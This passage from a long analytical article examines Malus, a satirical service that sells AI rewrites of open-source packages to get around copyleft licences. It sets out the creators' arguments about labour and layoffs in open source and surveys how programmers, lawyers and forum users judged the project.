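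Nolan had been making this argument for years before Malus. In his 2023 FOSDEM biography, he wrote that he looked for ways to change the incentives that lead companies and governments to exploit software users for profit. He gave a talk there that year based on his 2021 paper *The Evolution of Open Source*, which combines a history of free and open-source software (FOSS) with an economic analysis. In the abstract of the talk, *Winners and Losers in FOSS*, he wrote that the paper's main claim is that institutions control open source mainly through labour, not copyright.

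Suppose one company employs most of the engineers on a project. Anyone may copy and change the code, but the company decides what those engineers work on, and so which features get built and which problems wait. An unhappy volunteer has the same legal rights as the company but perhaps only four free hours a week. She could start a rival version, though she would need people to work on it.

According to *A not so short summary of FOSDEM*, Drees's account of attending the conference, Nolan also said in the talk that people still largely have no control over online shops and social media, even though these services run mostly on open-source code. He doubted that more open-source projects would help, because people who work on open source as part of their jobs far outnumber the volunteers. He proposed organizing at work and politically, and finding or creating new workplaces.

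So the exploited workers in Nolan's argument must include many salaried employees, but in its letter, MalusCorp thanks developers for unpaid hours. Unpaid volunteers make a better joke, though employees fit Nolan's 2023 argument better. MalusCorp's pitch doesn't point towards his remedies either, and a frightened developer could read the whole site without learning that he wanted workers to organize.

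The research is also in tension with the satire. If companies control open source mainly through the people they employ, escaping a licence should matter less than MalusCorp claims. The two are easier to reconcile if the threat is to the workers. A company that pays engineers to steer an outside project might need fewer of them once an AI can produce a private version. Nolan does not seem to have made this argument, but it would explain why he built a tool for getting around copyright even though he thought copyright was secondary.

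Nolan has also written about layoffs in open source. According to the captions in FOSDEM's *lets end open source together with this one simple trick*, he said on stage that recent research had found that layoffs over the previous three years had fallen disproportionately on the people who manage open source inside companies. He said these people sit "on the edge of the company" and struggle to convince their bosses that sharing code pays. He didn't name the research, describe its method or give a number, and he was already playing the salesman, so the remark is useful mainly as a lead.

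*Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) measures what layoffs at a major sponsor did to an open-source community. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was for years the main sponsor of the programming language Rust, and in August 2020 it cut about 250 jobs. The paper projects the earlier trends in activity across Rust's open-source libraries forward, using 10,000 simulated versions to allow for uncertainty, and compares the projection with what happened. Twenty weeks after the layoffs, the number of new projects and the number of new developers taking part were each more than 20 percent below the projection.

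This supports Nolan's view that a community can depend heavily on one employer, including people who never worked there. But it covers one language over a few months, and Rust has since grown a lot with money from other large companies. An optimist could take that growth as proof that open source survives layoffs, though Nolan could answer that the community merely changed sponsors.

The layoffs also seem to have had little to do with whether a company was in trouble. A researcher interviewed by the University of Washington (2025) pointed out that some companies cut jobs while making record profits. Layoffs can raise a share price, and companies copied one another once the biggest ones had made mass layoffs acceptable. The study behind the interview did not include executives, so its account of their motives is partly guesswork. If it is right, being good at the job never protected people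 much, which Nolan says developers refuse to believe.

### The interview in character

Nolan plays the chief executive again in *This company killed open source*, but less consistently than on stage. When the presenter asks what will happen to the maintainers, he says many are burnt out from dealing with other people's problems for nothing. He says MalusCorp is "liberating them from that responsibility" and that perhaps they can finally take a vacation. Volunteers can already take time off by ignoring their email, and MalusCorp doesn't offer them the pay or help they lack.

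He then compares maintainers to 18th-century weavers in the north of England. He says the weavers were the best in the world at their work and lived well on farms in Yorkshire until machines replaced them and they had to move to London, live in cramped housing and eat stale bread. When the presenter asks whether that is the future of open-source maintainers, Nolan answers, "Potentially."

The transcript garbles the name he gives the weavers, but he probably said "Luddites". His history is imprecise. The Luddites broke machines in the 1810s, the ones in Yorkshire mostly finished cloth rather than weaving it, and displaced textile workers were more likely to end up in a northern mill town than in London. The comparison still serves his purpose, because these were skilled people whose skill did not save them. But it undermines his sales pitch, since he has just promised maintainers a vacation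 and the comparison suggests they will end up poor.

Nolan drops the act here, as he does in several other places. He calls open source "a beautiful thing" that lets strangers put profit aside and build something together, then returns to character and calls it "fiscally insane". While explaining the burnout, he talks about injustice and exploitation, and he also used the word "exploitation" with 404 Media. When he says the same thing as chief executive and as a researcher, he probably means it. Other lines are part of the act, such as his earlier remark to the FOSDEM audience that nobody should run a stranger's code, since nobody would take a stranger's candy.

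Finally, the presenter asks Nolan whether he considers the project evil. Nolan replies that people who dislike Malus might like its customers even less, because the customers pay for the service. Suppliers often make this excuse, but Nolan would also blame the customers as a researcher. He then asks developers to treat Malus "maybe as inspiration, not as a singular enemy", and as a caricature of the world they are starting to live in.

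No real chief executive would call his company a caricature. The request also makes practical sense, because shutting down Malus would not stop companies from doing their own rewrites.

### What is known of Ayrey's aims

Ayrey's clearest motive is the quarrel over TruffleHog, but he did not use the FOSDEM talk to campaign about it. He introduced himself as the founder of a company built on TruffleHog and added, "we're not here to talk about that". The quarrel came up only near the end, when Nolan mentioned it.

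The nearest thing to a statement of purpose from Ayrey is the talk abstract he shares with Nolan. In it they ask what mass rewriting means for open source but don't answer the question. They don't mention labour, layoffs or exploitation.

On stage Ayrey objected to profiting from other people's labour, but by then he was playing the horrified partner. He may well hold that view himself, though his earlier questions about what copyright is for and what fast rewriting does to it are probably a better guide to his interests.

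Ayrey also has a commercial reason to care, because a cheap, lawful rewrite of his scanner, TruffleHog, would remove the protection that the AGPL gives it against competitors. He doesn't seem to have given this as a reason for making Malus, and if he had only wanted to protect the scanner, it would have been unwise to show a room full of lawyers how to copy it.

According to a forum user, Ayrey posted on Twitter that he still couldn't believe Nolan had "hooked it up to Stripe lol". If the report is accurate, the working checkout may have been more Nolan's idea than his. But Ayrey had already acted out the same surprise at FOSDEM, so he could have been continuing the joke in the post. Nolan told 404 Media that a working payment page had been "important for us", which suggests that Ayrey at least went along with it.

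The same user said Nolan had been replying to people who discussed the site, asking them whether the service should be legal and how to protect the future of open source. Neither man seems to have confirmed the user's guess that they wanted to force the issue into court.

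## How commentators judged the provocation

Nolan wanted developers to think about their jobs, but most people who judged Malus in public argued about whether a site that takes payments can still be a joke, how much danger open source is in, and whether Malus had added to that danger. Many of these opinions come from anonymous forum users, whose arguments may be good but aren't evidence of how many people agree with them.

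### Whether a joke can charge money

The best-known person to say no is Michael Paulson, a programmer known on YouTube as ThePrimeagen. He is almost certainly the unnamed presenter of *This can't be real*, because Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026) credits his channel with finding out that Malus takes money.

The presenter had assumed the site was satire, so he tested it by buying something. For 50 cents he got copies of two tiny JavaScript packages, left-pad and is-number. The original is-number, which checks whether a value is a number, comes with 111 tests. He replaced it with Malus's version and ran the tests again, and all of them passed.

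He also compared the two versions on screen and found them "vastly different". The original subtracts a number from itself and checks that the result is zero, while the copy uses a different method. The copy also checks twice that its input is a number, which he called classic AI-generated code.

This is better evidence that Malus works than the order from the Hacker News user who decided to delete the code. But it was also about the easiest order anyone could place, because the original is-number is only a few lines long and a model trained on public code has almost certainly seen it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Malus would handle Lodash.

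After he paid and received working code, the presenter decided that Malus could not be satire. When viewers suggested that it was both satire and a business, he answered that nobody can call something a joke and then ask for $100. He told one viewer to shut up for pointing out that comedians get paid for jokes.

The viewer had a point, but Malus customers, unlike a comedian's audience, pay for the thing the joke condemns. An anonymous commenter in a forum thread about 404 Media's report likewise thought that satire ends once somebody sells the service, and added that the makers had even used the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway.

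PC Gamer also objected that the excuse can never morally justify anything, even if it turns out to be true. Nolan said the line on stage, in character, as a joke about how companies excuse themselves. His own defence of the checkout is better. He thought developers would ignore a service that didn't work.

One forum reader, replying to Paulson, thought the makers were risking a lawsuit on purpose. The reader had perhaps seen the longer video that the presenter promised, and believed that the silly talk had a serious purpose and that the working service was part of it. An anonymous Slashdot commenter had a more elaborate theory that the makers could not invite people to upload stolen code, so they used open source as the example and were waiting for somebody to clone an expensive closed program and get sued.

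Little evidence supports either theory. Malus delivers its rewrites privately to whoever orders them, so the original authors are unlikely to find out. Someone who wanted a test case would do better to publish a rewrite of a package whose owner has lawyers to challenge it.

The presenter was probably wrong, though, to conclude that the company was simply trying to make money. A company with that aim would have tried to earn more than a few hundred dollars by April, and it probably would have left out the joke name Chad Stockholder.

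### Whether the copies are worth having

Mike McQuaid develops Homebrew, a popular tool for installing open-source programs. He told 404 Media that people were already doing what Malus describes, whether or not the site was satire. He blamed companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said treat the whole internet as training data and then claim that the output is new work, free of anyone's rights. He said this arguably made AI clean rooms inevitable.

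McQuaid thought the ethics were terrible even if the law allowed it, and he also had a practical objection. He called open source "an ongoing relationship", in which maintainers fix bugs, adapt the code to new machines and gain years of experience. A rewrite gives the customer a snapshot of the code without that upkeep or experience. He compared it to a fork, a separate version of a project, but one that nobody understands or watches for security flaws. He called the result "technical debt", the programmers' term for a shortcut that creates more work later.

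A Hacker News user gave an example of how a rewritten package might fail. It passes its tests on the first day, but weeks later it breaks on an unusual character that the original maintainer had dealt with years before, after three people reported the bug.

On Slashdot, one commenter jokingly asked where to get support when a Malus clone fails. Others replied that the customer could run the newest version of the original through Malus again. That would be cheap, at about $14 for Lodash, but each rewrite may break things that worked in the last one, so the customer's programmers would have to test everything again. This approach also requires the original maintainers to keep fixing bugs, although MalusCorp itself predicts that they will stop contributing.

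Heather Meeker, an open-source lawyer, argues from much the same facts that there is little to fear. She thought the site was fake and called it a troll and "political theater". She imagines a company that builds a device on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and wants to keep its changes secret. The company could have an AI rewrite the kernel, but would then have to maintain it alone. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate that private forks require an average of 5,160 hours of labour, costing $258,000, per release cycle. She thinks no self-respecting developer would choose that over complying with the licence.

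If she is right, McQuaid's objection is also a reason for him to worry less, because companies will avoid copies that are expensive to maintain. But her example, Linux, suits her argument unusually well because it is enormous and changes all the time. A company with its own version of left-pad would have almost nothing to maintain, since left-pad hardly ever needs to change. Her estimate is also for forks maintained by people, and an AI that can write a package can probably do some of the later repairs.

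A forum reader noted that a company like Amazon has enough engineers to maintain rewritten code, while many others don't. The companies best able to leave open source are therefore the large ones, which also employ many of the people who work on it.

### Whether the danger is new

In Pluralistic, Doctorow called Malus an "interesting stunt" but thought the risk to free software was "substantially overstated". One of his reasons is that nobody can own the code Malus delivers. Another is that companies were taking from the commons without giving back long before they had AI.

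His main example is cloud services, but he also describes "tivoization", named after the maker of the TiVo television recorder. A company provides the source code for the free software on a device it sells, as the licence requires, but a digital lock stops the device from running any version the owner has changed. Tampering with the lock is a felony under American law, so the owner has the right to improve the program but cannot lawfully use the improved version on that device.

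Fontana, the GPL co-author who sided with Blanchard in the chardet dispute, has also argued that the open source movement's definitions of freedom are "anchored to an earlier technological world", according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. The freedoms to run, study, modify and share a program date from the early days of software.

Doctorow is right that the problem is older than AI, but a new version of it can still do harm. Tivoization at least leaves the public with source code that others can use in a different device. A company that replaces a copyleft package with a private rewrite doesn't have to publish anything.

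He also argues that reimplementation is "the bedrock of free software". The Linux operating system, which some people call GNU/Linux, began as a rewrite of AT&T's Unix. Free-software developers also rewrite each other's programs, often because they dislike the licence. On Slashdot, an anonymous commenter asked how MalusCorp differed from volunteers who write a free alternative to a commercial product. Another thought it was weird to leave intentions out of an ethical argument.

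The comparison with GNU is a strong argument against changing the law, because a rule that stopped Malus might have stopped GNU as well. It is less reassuring, because the people who rewrote Unix published the result and maintained it for decades, while a Malus customer gets a private copy. Doctorow also concedes that a troll could publish a public-domain clone of every popular project, which would confuse users and might demoralize the developers.

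Meeker is calmer still, and her argument doesn't depend on who owns AI-written code. She thinks copyleft has been dying for two decades because developers have increasingly chosen permissive licences. In the 1990s the GPL forced large companies to share their improvements. Over time they learned that sharing was cheaper than each inventing the same thing, and they kept sharing without much need for threats. She compares closed software to smoking, which laws helped reduce but people mostly gave up because they came to see it as a bad idea.

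She thinks the main harm would be to dual licensing, in which a company publishes a program under the GPL and sells exceptions to customers who can't comply with the license. The database company MySQL pioneered this model in the 1990s, but few companies still rely on it.

Meeker's history is persuasive as an account of why companies cooperate now, but like the turkey's evidence, it dates from before rewriting became cheap.

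### What lawyers and free-software groups advised

No free-software organization seems to have published a verdict on Malus itself. The closest is a comment on chardet by Zoë Kooyman of the Free Software Foundation, the group behind the GPL. According to AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, she warned against calling an AI rewrite "clean" when the model was trained on the source code. Her objection is to the method's name and doesn't address what developers should do about the method.

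Techstrong's *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* predicted that the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, would quickly defend any projects that a real company copied. The prediction is doubtful for the EFF, which supported Google against Oracle and has long defended reverse engineering, so it might not want a court to extend copyright to stop a rewrite.

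The law firm Marks & Clerk read the project as a satirical warning about a "very serious" potential loophole. The firm suggested that developers consider patents, which can protect what a program does, and publish less documentation that might help an AI write a specification.

Neither suggestion would help most maintainers. A patent costs more than a volunteer is likely to spend on a free package, and the open-source movement has mostly opposed software patents. Publishing less documentation would make a package harder for everyone to use and would do little to stop an agent that reads the source code, as Malus's probably does.

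Plagiarism Today concluded that copyright law was not the problem, because letting people own ideas would do much more harm than good. Its writer warned buyers that he would not blindly trust two AI systems to produce code that both works and avoids infringement. He noted that the site doesn't identify the models it uses, and that its "Our Robots" link didn't work.

### Whether Malus gave people the idea

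Some critics accepted that the makers meant well but worried about imitators. Techstrong quotes Paulson's prediction that if Malus disappeared, "somebody will put it back up, somebody will make the money". He thought a successful imitator would kill open-source software. The presenter of *This company killed open source* imagined a competitor with "less incendiary commentary", which might use Malus to copy Malus.

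Forum users made the same prediction as a joke. One on Hacker News imagined two teenagers who had discovered the site within the last hour and were already building a real one. Another thought somebody's senior management had probably started a project.

The best reply is that the idea was already in circulation. Ayrey accuses MongoDB of using AI to rewrite his rules in 2025, before the website existed. AI Productivity reports that Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, had an AI read a competitor's documentation and write a working platform for running online services. Perens said the economics of software development were "dead, gone, over, kaput!" One Hacker News user pointed out that nobody needed a company like Malus, because ordinary coding tools could already do the job for small projects.

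Malus therefore gave competitors little new information about the technique, though it may have made some managers aware of it. As of December 2026, no commercial imitator seems to have attracted similar attention. That is only slightly reassuring, because a company that rewrites packages for its own use has no reason to announce it.

Plagiarism Today's writer worried about giving a joke too much "oxygen". He said so near the end of a long article about it.

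### People who welcomed it

A few readers liked MalusCorp's service. In the thread about 404 Media's report, one anonymous commenter argued that public code is just information and that an AI learns patterns from it as any developer would. The commenter felt that enforcing a licence on the output was like trying to own ideas. Someone replied that copyleft is about keeping later versions public, which has little to do with owning ideas.

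Another commenter there thought people should be able to earn a living from products built on open source. Someone replied that they generally can if they comply with the licence, and that Malus is a tool for not complying. The reply is correct, even for products built on GPL code.

The most radical supporter, on Hacker News, called the idea an unmitigated good and wanted to "break the system". They expected AI to take software jobs whatever anyone did, and feared a slow decline in which workers lose a little at a time while companies pretend nothing is wrong. A sudden collapse, they argued, would force society to deal with the problem. Someone else replied that many volunteers ask for nothing in return except respect for their licences, and that if companies ignore the licences, the volunteers may leave and nobody will replace them.

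This was one of the few reactions to discuss what happens to the workers, which is Nolan's subject. But its author wanted to speed up the collapse, while Nolan has proposed that workers organize.

### Turning the method on closed software

Many forum users proposed using the same method on companies' own software. In the thread about 404 Media's report, people suggested rewriting Windows, Adobe's programs and the PlayStation's system software. One proposed a service called "buenus", from the Spanish for "good", that would turn closed programs into AGPL ones. Another predicted that companies would object once this happened on a large scale, and that the whole business would then go away.

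On Slashdot, one commenter recommended using Microsoft's Copilot to rewrite Windows, because Microsoft would have to argue against its own defence of Copilot if it sued. Another said a friend, an intellectual-property lawyer, was working on a clone of Microsoft Office to see how far he could get. A more cautious commenter noted that documentation is enough only to match a program's features. A true replacement must also reproduce its odd behaviour and bugs, because other software may depend on them, and finding them requires the program itself.

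Blanchard expected commercial software to suffer too. He told 404 Media that time and money had always been bigger obstacles to rewrites than licences of either kind. One of his examples was Wine, which lets Linux run Windows software and took volunteers many years to develop. As a professional programmer, he was not happy about the threat to the business of selling software, but he thought it was too late to stop. Tangermann connected Malus to the fear among firms that rent out software online that their customers might use AI to build their own versions. That fear had already contributed to large falls in software shares.

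Brandon Thomas used Claude to make early replacements for seven Adobe programs, which is close to what the forum users had in mind. The replacements suggest that AI can at least begin to rebuild closed software. But Walled Culture mentioned no lawsuit over them, and the legal fight that some of the users predicted does not seem to have begun.

### Complaints about the AI-made material

Some people who accepted the message disliked how Ayrey and Nolan delivered it. 404 Media called the FOSDEM talk "AI slop heavy", "slop" being the usual insult for careless AI output. PC Gamer noted that the story of the turkey came from an AI-generated video. The presenter of *This can't be real* mocked text on the website that changed alignment when he zoomed in, and judged the whole site to be AI-generated.

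One disappointed Hacker News user liked the motive and thought the points were valid, but asked why anyone would waste them on text written by a language model.

One defence is that the AI-made material suited the subject. A company that wants to replace programmers with AI would be unlikely to hire a copywriter, and the talk needed AI-made examples to show how fast copying had become. This defence is strong for the rewritten bookkeeping manual, which directly demonstrated that speed. It is weaker for the turkey video, because a person could have told the story just as effectively. Using AI was also an awkward choice for a project about people losing work to machines.

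Some readers also admired the writing. A Slashdot user posted a passage in which MalusCorp admits that "exploitative" describes its business reasonably accurately. MalusCorp adds that the word also fits every company that uses open source without contributing, and that it is merely honest about doing so. Other readers rated the post as highly insightful. One replied that a company helps a project even by only using its code, because employees learn the software and may later recommend it or contribute to it.

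Ayrey and Nolan do not seem to have said how much of the website an AI wrote, so its critics and admirers may have been judging an AI's prose, Nolan's, or a mixture.
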